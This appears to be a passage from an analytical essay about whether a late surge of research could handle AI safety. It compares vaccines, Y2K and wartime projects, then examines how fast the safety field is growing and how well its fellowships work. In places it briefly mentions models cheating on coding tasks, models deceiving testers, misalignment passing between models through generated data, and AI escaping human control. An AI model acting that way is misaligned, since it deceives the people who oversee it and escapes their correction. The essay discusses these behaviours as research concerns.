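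### Eleven months to a vaccine

The vaccines were the pandemic's greatest research success. The table covers the two that used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Moderna developed one, and Pfizer and BioNTech developed the other.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
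| 27 July | Both vaccines enter their final trials | 199 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report that theirs works | 304 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 327 |

Moderna and its government partners settled on a design within days of seeing the genome. Four-fifths of the 327 days came after the first injection. Extra scientists could not have shortened this part much, because a trial has to wait until enough of its volunteers have caught the disease. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, saved time by supporting several vaccines at once and building factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Its organisers explicitly modelled it on the Manhattan Project (Gross and Sampat, *Crisis Innovation*, 2022).

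The designers could work so fast because other people had already solved the hardest problems. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions to make a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Injected mRNA used to cause too much inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the molecule's building blocks prevented most of it. Other researchers spent years developing tiny particles of fat that carry such molecules into cells, and American regulators approved the first drug to use these particles in 2018.

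The vaccines copy the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and the immune system needs to be exposed to the earlier shape. In 2017 a group that included Barney Graham and Jason McLellan reported how to hold the spike of a related coronavirus, MERS, in that shape by changing two of its amino acids. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech made the same two changes to the spike in their vaccines.

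#### What the surge could have done without the earlier work

There would probably still have been a vaccine without mRNA. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine put the gene for the spike protein into a harmless chimpanzee virus and did not use the stabilised spike. Britain authorised it on 30 December 2020, four weeks after the first vaccine. But it also depended on earlier research, as the Oxford team had already tested a MERS vaccine of the same type in people.

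A third company's vaccine, made by CureVac, shows what might have happened if one of the pieces had been missing. It used mRNA and the stabilised spike, but not the altered building block, and was 48% effective in the final trial, compared with about 95% for the other two. The comparison is not exact, because CureVac used a lower dose and ran its trial when newer variants were spreading.

HIV research better shows what a large field can do without a method that works. The field peaked in 2016 at 54,409 active authors, according to Ioannidis and colleagues. It had a clear goal, a lot of money and more than 30 years of research, but still no effective vaccine. HIV is a much harder target than the coronavirus because it mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of infected cells. Adding researchers may still have helped, but it did not make the timetable predictable.

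Even if the emergency had made research five times as fast, the COVID-19 teams would have needed three years to repeat the 15 years of work that followed Karikó and Weissman's paper, and only then could anyone have designed the vaccine. Britain authorised the first vaccine after 11 months, when the pandemic had already killed about 1.5 million people by the official count.

The early research on modified mRNA and stabilised spike proteins took a fairly small number of specialists, which gives Hanson some support. He proposes keeping between ten and 100 people on AI risk until the problems appear, and that might be about the right number. But he wants them to think in general terms about what could go wrong, whereas the vaccine specialists spent years on technical research and could draw on the work of many thousands of other biologists.

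### The Year 2000 repairs

Computer programmers are a purer example of a successful late start. To save memory, they had long stored years as two digits. On 1 January 2000 the year would become 00, so a program that subtracted a birth year of 65 would get an age of −65 instead of 35. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in 1971, but most organisations did little until the second half of the 1990s.

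They then had to find the dates, correct them and test the result. They could expand every year to four digits or tell the program to read, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. Organisations could all repair their own systems at the same time, and programmers who knew the old languages, including some who came out of retirement, could start at once. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. Very few serious failures followed.

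Waiting had some advantages. By the late 1990s programmers had better tools for searching code, and companies had retired many old programs without having to fix them. But programmers had also kept writing new code with the same fault. Some chose the quicker repair, which caused a few systems to fail in January 2020 because they read 20 as 1920.

It is hard to tell how much of the spending was necessary. Countries that did far less also had few failures, which critics take as evidence of waste. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old computers and received repaired software from abroad. Either way, the repairs show that a late effort can work when everyone knows the date and the task, but the work required no new science.

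### Four conditions for a late surge

The successful efforts had a goal that people could recognise when they reached it, relevant science to build on, and workers whose skills carried over. They also had a deadline or a growing harm that everyone could see. The table compares them with two efforts that failed and with AI safety.

| Case | Defined goal | Existing science | Transferable skills | Visible deadline | Result |
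|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Yes | Yes | Yes | War, end date unknown | Success within about a year, then steady improvement |
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Mostly | Yes | War, end date unknown | Success, but after Germany's surrender |
| Synthetic penicillin | Yes | No | Yes | War, end date unknown | Failure during the war |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deaths rising daily | Success in 11 months |
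| HIV vaccine by 2016 | Yes | Not enough | Yes | Deaths, but no single date | Failure |
| Year 2000 repairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exact date | Few serious failures |
| AI safety | For some problems | Disputed | For much of the work | No agreed date | |

The clearest difference between the failures and the successes is that the failures lacked existing science to build on. Six cases are too few to prove much, and historians remember successful emergencies better than failed ones. It is also easier to say that enough science existed once a project has succeeded. In 1940, for example, Bush's own committee disagreed about whether fission had any military use.

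#### Whether AI safety has a defined goal

Some safety problems have goals as clear as those of the Year 2000 repairs. For example, engineers can confirm by testing that a system like OpenAI's can halt a misbehaving model. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a very capable AI would still pursue its developers' aims if it no longer had to. Researchers disagree about what would count as progress on this problem, and recruiting a thousand more would not resolve that disagreement.

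#### Whether enough science exists

An optimist can point out that developers already have several methods to build on, including training on human feedback, monitoring, and tools for looking inside models. The optimist would compare AI safety to natural penicillin, where a method worked on a small scale and people needed to improve and expand it. Soares would compare it to synthetic penicillin because, in his view, nobody understands what they are trying to make. Wartime history cannot show whether the optimist or Soares is right.

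The fission programme offers some hope even to people who share Soares's view, because it shows that a surge of research can fill some gaps in the science. OSRD paid for basic research on uranium during the emergency, and the first controlled chain reaction came a year after Pearl Harbor. But the physicists had a theory they could use to decide what to measure.

Someone also has to do the earlier research that a surge draws on. If every funder of AI safety had postponed since 2014, a surge today would have much less to build on. Postponing is safest for one funder when others keep doing the research, so advice to postpone works less well if every funder follows it.

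#### Whether machine-learning researchers can transfer

The strongest part of the case for a late surge in AI safety research is that many people already have relevant skills. A thousand recruits would be less than 3% of the people who attended NeurIPS in 2026. Machine-learning researchers know how to train models and run experiments, and much safety research uses the same code and computers. Testing whether a model cheats on programming tasks is a small change of subject for someone who studies how to make models better at programming, and the evidence on pivots suggests that person should lose little by switching.

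Many of these people also work for the companies that would need them. An AI company could reassign its staff in a day, without having to compete for them on pay. Suppose it has 100 safety researchers and 1,000 who work on making its models more capable, and it moves 300 of these capabilities researchers to safety. With a returns exponent (λ) of 0.5, safety research output doubles and capabilities research output falls by 16%. The slowdown in capabilities research also gives the safety researchers a little more time, an advantage the physicists of 1941 could not gain by changing subject.

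One reason for caution is that moving to conceptual work on goals and agency, which Soares thinks will take longest, is a much bigger change than moving to experiments. Another is that AI agents can already do a growing share of the coding and experiments, so the skills that transfer most easily may become the least scarce. A surge would mostly need people with good judgement about which results to trust, and machine-learning experience develops only part of that judgement.

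The researchers' employers may also refuse to release them. During the war, companies had one customer and a common enemy. AI companies compete with each other, and a company that moved its best researchers to safety work would worry about falling behind. Unless governments step in, AI safety looks more in this respect like climate research, as Gross and Sampat describe it, than like the Manhattan Project.

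#### Whether the deadline is visible

OSRD did not know when the war would end, just as nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. It moved quickly because its leaders believed every month mattered. A definite date helps with planning, but urgency may be enough to get people to move. AI safety could have that urgency after a frightening enough event.

The greater difference is how much harm people can survive while researchers work. Most people survived the 11 months without a vaccine, though very many died, and the Allies fought the early part of the war without most of what OSRD later gave them. A research surge against AI that had escaped human control might not have even a few months. It would have longer only if early failures are as limited as Hanson expects.

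### Preparing to move people later

Even OSRD relied on earlier preparation. In the summer of 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, Bush's committee surveyed universities to find out what equipment and researchers they had. Staff used the list throughout the war and called it "the Bible". Medical committees also began preparing a year before their projects had funding. During the pandemic, the NIH was slow to move to new problems, partly because of its ordinary review process. Gross and Sampat suggest that governments create emergency grants, or an agency activated only in a crisis.

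AI safety funders could do the same fairly cheaply. They could keep a list of machine-learning researchers who are willing to move, and agree in advance with employers on when to release them and which models they could use. They could also pay people to try the work. Myers knew of no grant whose only purpose was to help scientists change their focus. Giving 1,000 machine-learning researchers three months each in a safety team would take 250 researcher-years and cost a quarter as much as employing them all for a year. But if each experienced safety researcher could look after five visitors at a time, hosting everyone within a year would keep 50 experienced researchers busy, so the plan requires a safety field that is already working.

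## How fast AI safety research itself has grown

AI safety has never had an emergency expansion, but it has grown for more than a decade, so we can ask how far a surge would have to exceed its normal pace. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) provides a detailed public count. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025, his estimates were about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in total.

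These figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. McAleese used Google and an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He found 67 active technical organisations, most of them founded since 2020.

| What he counted | Period | Growth per year | Years to double |
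|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 21% | 3.6 |
| Technical organisations, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 24% | 3.2 |
| Technical staff, his two counts | 2022–2025 | 26% | 3.0 |
| All staff, his two counts | 2022–2025 | 40% | 2.1 |

At these rates, the field would need between seven and 12 years to grow from 1,100 people to the 10,000 in Hanson's comparison.

The fitted curve for staff probably understates growth. McAleese's list has only one staff figure for each organisation, so the curve seems to count each one at its 2025 size from the year it opened. That would give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The 40% figure, however, is probably too high. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the non-technical staff on the 2025 list, nearly three times his total for 2022. Some of them must have grown, but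 he may also have missed some in 2022.

The totals are more doubtful than the growth rates. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. The commenter's own centre was listed with ten technical staff but had about 18. Someone from a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people replied that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. McAleese accepted both points. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had already suspected that safety research was growing faster at universities than at the new organisations.

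Counts of safety researchers may differ most for the AI companies. In 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four of them, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25. A year of hiring can explain only part of that difference, so the two counts must have used different definitions of safety work.

There is no reliable total for 2026. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, looked for one in the spring and found none more recent than 2023. If McAleese's total kept growing by 21–40% a year, it would now be roughly 1,300 to 1,500.

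### Safety compared with capabilities research

Money for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025 and may nearly triple in 2026. Żurek thinks it provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, which would put the philanthropic total for 2025 below about $700 million, excluding spending by governments and AI companies. She cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide are AI safety grantmakers. If they give away $1 billion this year, each has to find good uses for $17–33 million on average.

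Published research is harder to count, because people disagree about which papers are about safety. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest, and by 2025 there were more than 300. But researchers choose these labels themselves, so when a label is fashionable, the number of people using it can grow faster than the amount of work being done.

Estimates of growth in capabilities research differ even more. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a mentoring fellowship for new safety researchers, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that frontier AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year. A commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated that the capabilities field was growing 30–40% a year, based partly on the number of machine-learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years. Attendance at NeurIPS grew by 24% a year,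 about as fast as technical safety.

If safety research grows by 25% a year and capabilities research by 35%, the number of safety researchers for each capabilities researcher falls by about a fifth in three years. If capabilities research instead doubles every year, that ratio falls by three-quarters over the same period. The 35% estimate seems more believable for the whole field, but the few companies Kidd had in mind are the ones most likely to build dangerous systems. Headcounts are becoming a worse measure of both kinds of research as AI agents take over more of the work.

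### From an introductory course to a job

Many newcomers start with a university group or an introductory course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact. Some then join a part-time project like SPAR, which is remote and pays no stipend, or a bootcamp like ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills. The next step is usually a full-time, paid fellowship of about three months, doing research under a mentor. MATS, one such fellowship, gave about 75% of a recent cohort a six-month extension. Afterwards, fellows look for jobs at safety organisations, AI companies or government institutes, and a few start their own organisations.

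Fellows can produce substantial research. Anthropic describes a project from its fellowship in which a model that preferred owls generated number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after careful filtering, but only if both models had the same base model.

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that the paid fellowships accept only 3–10% of applicants. It adds, from anecdotal evidence, that the typical successful applicant already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or the equivalent. One route in the guide begins with a three-day hackathon. Between 5% and 20% of submissions lead to a place in a four-to-six-week studio, and 40% of studio participants continue to a fellowship, so 2–8% of hackathon submissions lead to a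 fellowship.

Timing is another obstacle, because most programmes recruit once or twice a year, with short application windows (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*). Recent additions to the map include a residency for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals, so some programmes are now trying to recruit people who need less training.

### Applicants, mentors and posts

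Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She gives no source for the first figure, and the second comes from her own research, which she had not yet published. Both figures are plausible but less reliable than a published count.

A 3% acceptance rate makes getting into a fellowship look harder than it is, because people apply to several. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five fellowships has a 14% chance of getting into at least one.

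The number of fellows is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same were true of all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, at least 1,600 people would join the field this year, more than McAleese counted in the entire field. To grow 25–40% from his 2025 total, the field would need only about 275 to 440 more people, plus replacements for those who leave. Some people take more than one fellowship, and others go to companies and universities that McAleese mostly missed. MATS is also unusually prestigious, and Żurek suspects that shorter or remote programmes keep fewer of their fellows in the field. Even so, there probably aren't enough jobs for all these fellows.

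Kidd's figures for MATS support the same conclusion. Fellowship applications are rising by 80% a year, while the number of researchers who go on to work in the field is rising by 25%. At these rates, after three years there would be almost six times as many applications but only about twice as many new researchers.

MATS Research looked for the cause in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others, so organisations preferred recruits who could work alone from the start. AI tools make this worse because beginners often accept badly designed code written by an AI agent, while experienced engineers notice the problem. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

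Applications to mentor at MATS are rising even faster than applications from fellows, so the shortage of mentors is not due to a lack of volunteers. MATS accepted only 27% of would-be mentors for its winter 2026 programme, compared with all of them in summer 2022. Kidd says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Research managers are also hard to find, although Żurek points out that a person can manage research well without being a great researcher.

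Jobs are limited too. MATS Research found that internal headcount limits stopped some large organisations from hiring even when they had people to supervise recruits. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security jobs on one popular job board. It counts about 1,200 postings a year, or roughly one for every two fellows who graduate in 2026. Many of the jobs require experience that recent fellows lack. Żurek reports that nearly half of the postings from AI companies asked for information security skills, which few programmes teach.

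The field has plenty of junior applicants but too few people to supervise, manage or fund them. Several fellowships have left places empty, yet some strong applicants still fail to get in because reviewers have little time for each application. Better selection might fill those places, but it would not create the jobs that fellows need afterwards.

### The audit of 17 talent programmes

Even the alumni who find jobs might have found them without a fellowship. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, checked what 17 talent programmes had published about their results.

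| What the programmes published | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for their alumni survey | 2 |
| Caveats next to their headline figure | 2 |

Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on such programmes. The total raised is probably higher, because she also mentions $50 million for the organisation Kairos and $35 million for BlueDot, a total of $85 million. BlueDot published a claim that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define "impactful" or give the number of graduates behind the percentage. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

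MATS was among the most open. In its alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. But only 46% of alumni answered, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, and "possibly" is weak evidence. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend, because people that keen might have entered the field anyway.

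A placement adds a researcher to the field only if two conditions hold. The person would not have entered otherwise, and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. As a rough formula,

researchers added = fellows × share placed × share who would not have entered otherwise × share of posts that would have lacked an equally good candidate

With 2,250 fellows, 80% of them placed, and a 50% chance for each of the last two factors, the result is 450. If each of those chances were 20%, it would be 72. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so we cannot use the number of graduates to tell how fast fellowships expand the field.

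Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner. In its survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. The founder of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has said Apollo would not exist without MATS. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had assessed MATS in detail several times but never published the results. He thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside review because it had trouble raising money, and that better-funded programmes therefore had less reason to do the same.

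His point about speed matters if AI may arrive soon. A fellowship that brings a researcher into the field a year early adds one researcher-year, even if she would have joined anyway. But a comparison group could test this claim too, by measuring how long rejected applicants take to find their first safety job. A commenter with experience in global health called the lack of evaluation "borderline neglectful". ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

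### A study that would measure the effect

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Most programmes already have scores for their applicants. If the last person admitted scored 71 and the first person rejected scored 70, they are probably about equally able, so a large difference in their later careers probably comes from the fellowship.

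Some evidence suggests that scores near the cutoff are mostly noise. One senior researcher rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The main outcome would be whether each person worked full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and a second would be whether they had published. Researchers could find much of this on public profiles, without surveys. To prevent bias, they should register the definitions in advance, and whoever classifies the careers should not know who was admitted. Programmes would also need a lawful basis for using old application data.

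No single programme is large enough for this comparison. Suppose 40% of rejected applicants end up in AI safety. Even a simple comparison would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that admission raises the share to 60%, and about 385 to detect a rise to 50%. Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, and only some of those fellows are close to the cutoff. If 17 programmes each ran two cohorts a year and contributed ten people from each side of the cutoff per cohort, there would be 340 in each group after a year. A full discontinuity analysis would need more, because it also has to allow for the effect of the score itself.

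Some rejected applicants will get into another fellowship, so the study would measure the value of one programme over the alternatives and could understate how useful fellowships are in general. Selection is also more complicated than a single cutoff. At MATS, individual mentors choose their fellows, and ML4Good sometimes admits everyone above a fixed standard.

Several commenters raised the deeper objection that a few exceptional people may produce most of a cohort's benefit, and that these people are rarely near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible if success means finding a job, but less so if it means founding an organisation with someone they met on the programme. One commenter suggested a randomised trial among the best applicants, which would cover this group. Kidd feared that such a trial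 would waste the time of the top mentors, who are volunteers and want to choose whom they work with.

None of these designs shows whether an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. To find out, researchers could ask hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was in the final round and what they would have done without the successful candidate. Experts could judge work from both groups without knowing who wrote it, to help estimate how much the additional researchers contribute. But some of that research may matter only years later, and experts disagree about which safety research is useful at all.

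### Whether fast growth dilutes the field

That disagreement is also behind a dispute about how fast the field should grow. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025, Kidd wanted to make the field ten to 100 times as large in eight years, which would take growth of 33–78% a year. At 25% a year, it would be only six times as large. He blamed the slow growth partly on an influential 2022 memo that warned a mass movement would lower the quality of the field. He noted that the AI companies kept growing without any such worry.

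Kidd thinks the field can handle weaker newcomers by keeping high standards for grants and advanced programmes, and by cutting funding if growth becomes unmanageable. Most talented people do not work on AI safety, so growth does not have to lower average quality. Even if it did, he would expect more good work in total.

Habryka replied that filtering gets harder as more people want to get in. Applicants learn to imitate whatever the field rewards, and those it turns away may pressure it to lower its standards. He also rejected the companies' growth as a model. Much of the expansion in safety research goes to those same companies, and he thinks this expansion has hardly made AI safer and has pressured researchers to understate the risks. A safety organisation can work on the wrong problem for years, whereas a business that builds something useless loses customers.

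#### The quarrel over MATS

The two then disagreed about MATS, Kidd's programme. Habryka said that the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd rejected the second claim. He pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen.

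Habryka was right that the acceptance rate proves little, since it would also fall if many unsuitable people applied, but he had no measurements to support his own view. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought that quality had slipped slightly, but that the fourth had also contained more very weak participants. Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that most of them had already taken part by the time later cohorts began.

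Kidd and Habryka could both be right, because they value different things. Kidd said most mentors now want people who can run experiments well, and he considers that an improvement. Habryka wants people who understand why the problem is hard and can choose what to work on. Another mentor, who had looked at a recent cohort's posters, found most of the projects rather shallow. He thought fellows had good reason to choose work that would quickly look impressive, because their careers depended on it.

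Growing the field can also add to the danger. A former recruiter for MIRI recalled that his clearest success, someone he had persuaded to take AI safety seriously, soon left to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier companies. Another 22% work on safety at for-profit companies, and whether that is a success depends on if one accepts Habryka's view of those companies.

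#### More good work that is harder to find

Suppose that 100 people in a field of 1,000 do important work. The field then adds 9,000 people, 2% of whom do important work. The number doing important work nearly triples to 280, which supports Kidd. But they are now only 2.8% of the field, so a funder has to look at about 36 people to find one of them, up from ten. If funders and mentors cannot tell who they are, the extra 180 may get little support, and some of the original 100 may lose theirs.

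How fast the field can safely grow therefore depends on how well people can recognise good work, and the senior researchers and grantmakers who can do that are already in short supply. This is a reason to increase their number first, and to grow faster in areas with clear tests of success, such as finding ways around a model's safeguards, than in conceptual research.

Kidd's eight years end in late 2033. If Lifland and his colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, the field would not quite double between now and the end of that year, even if it grew 78% a year.
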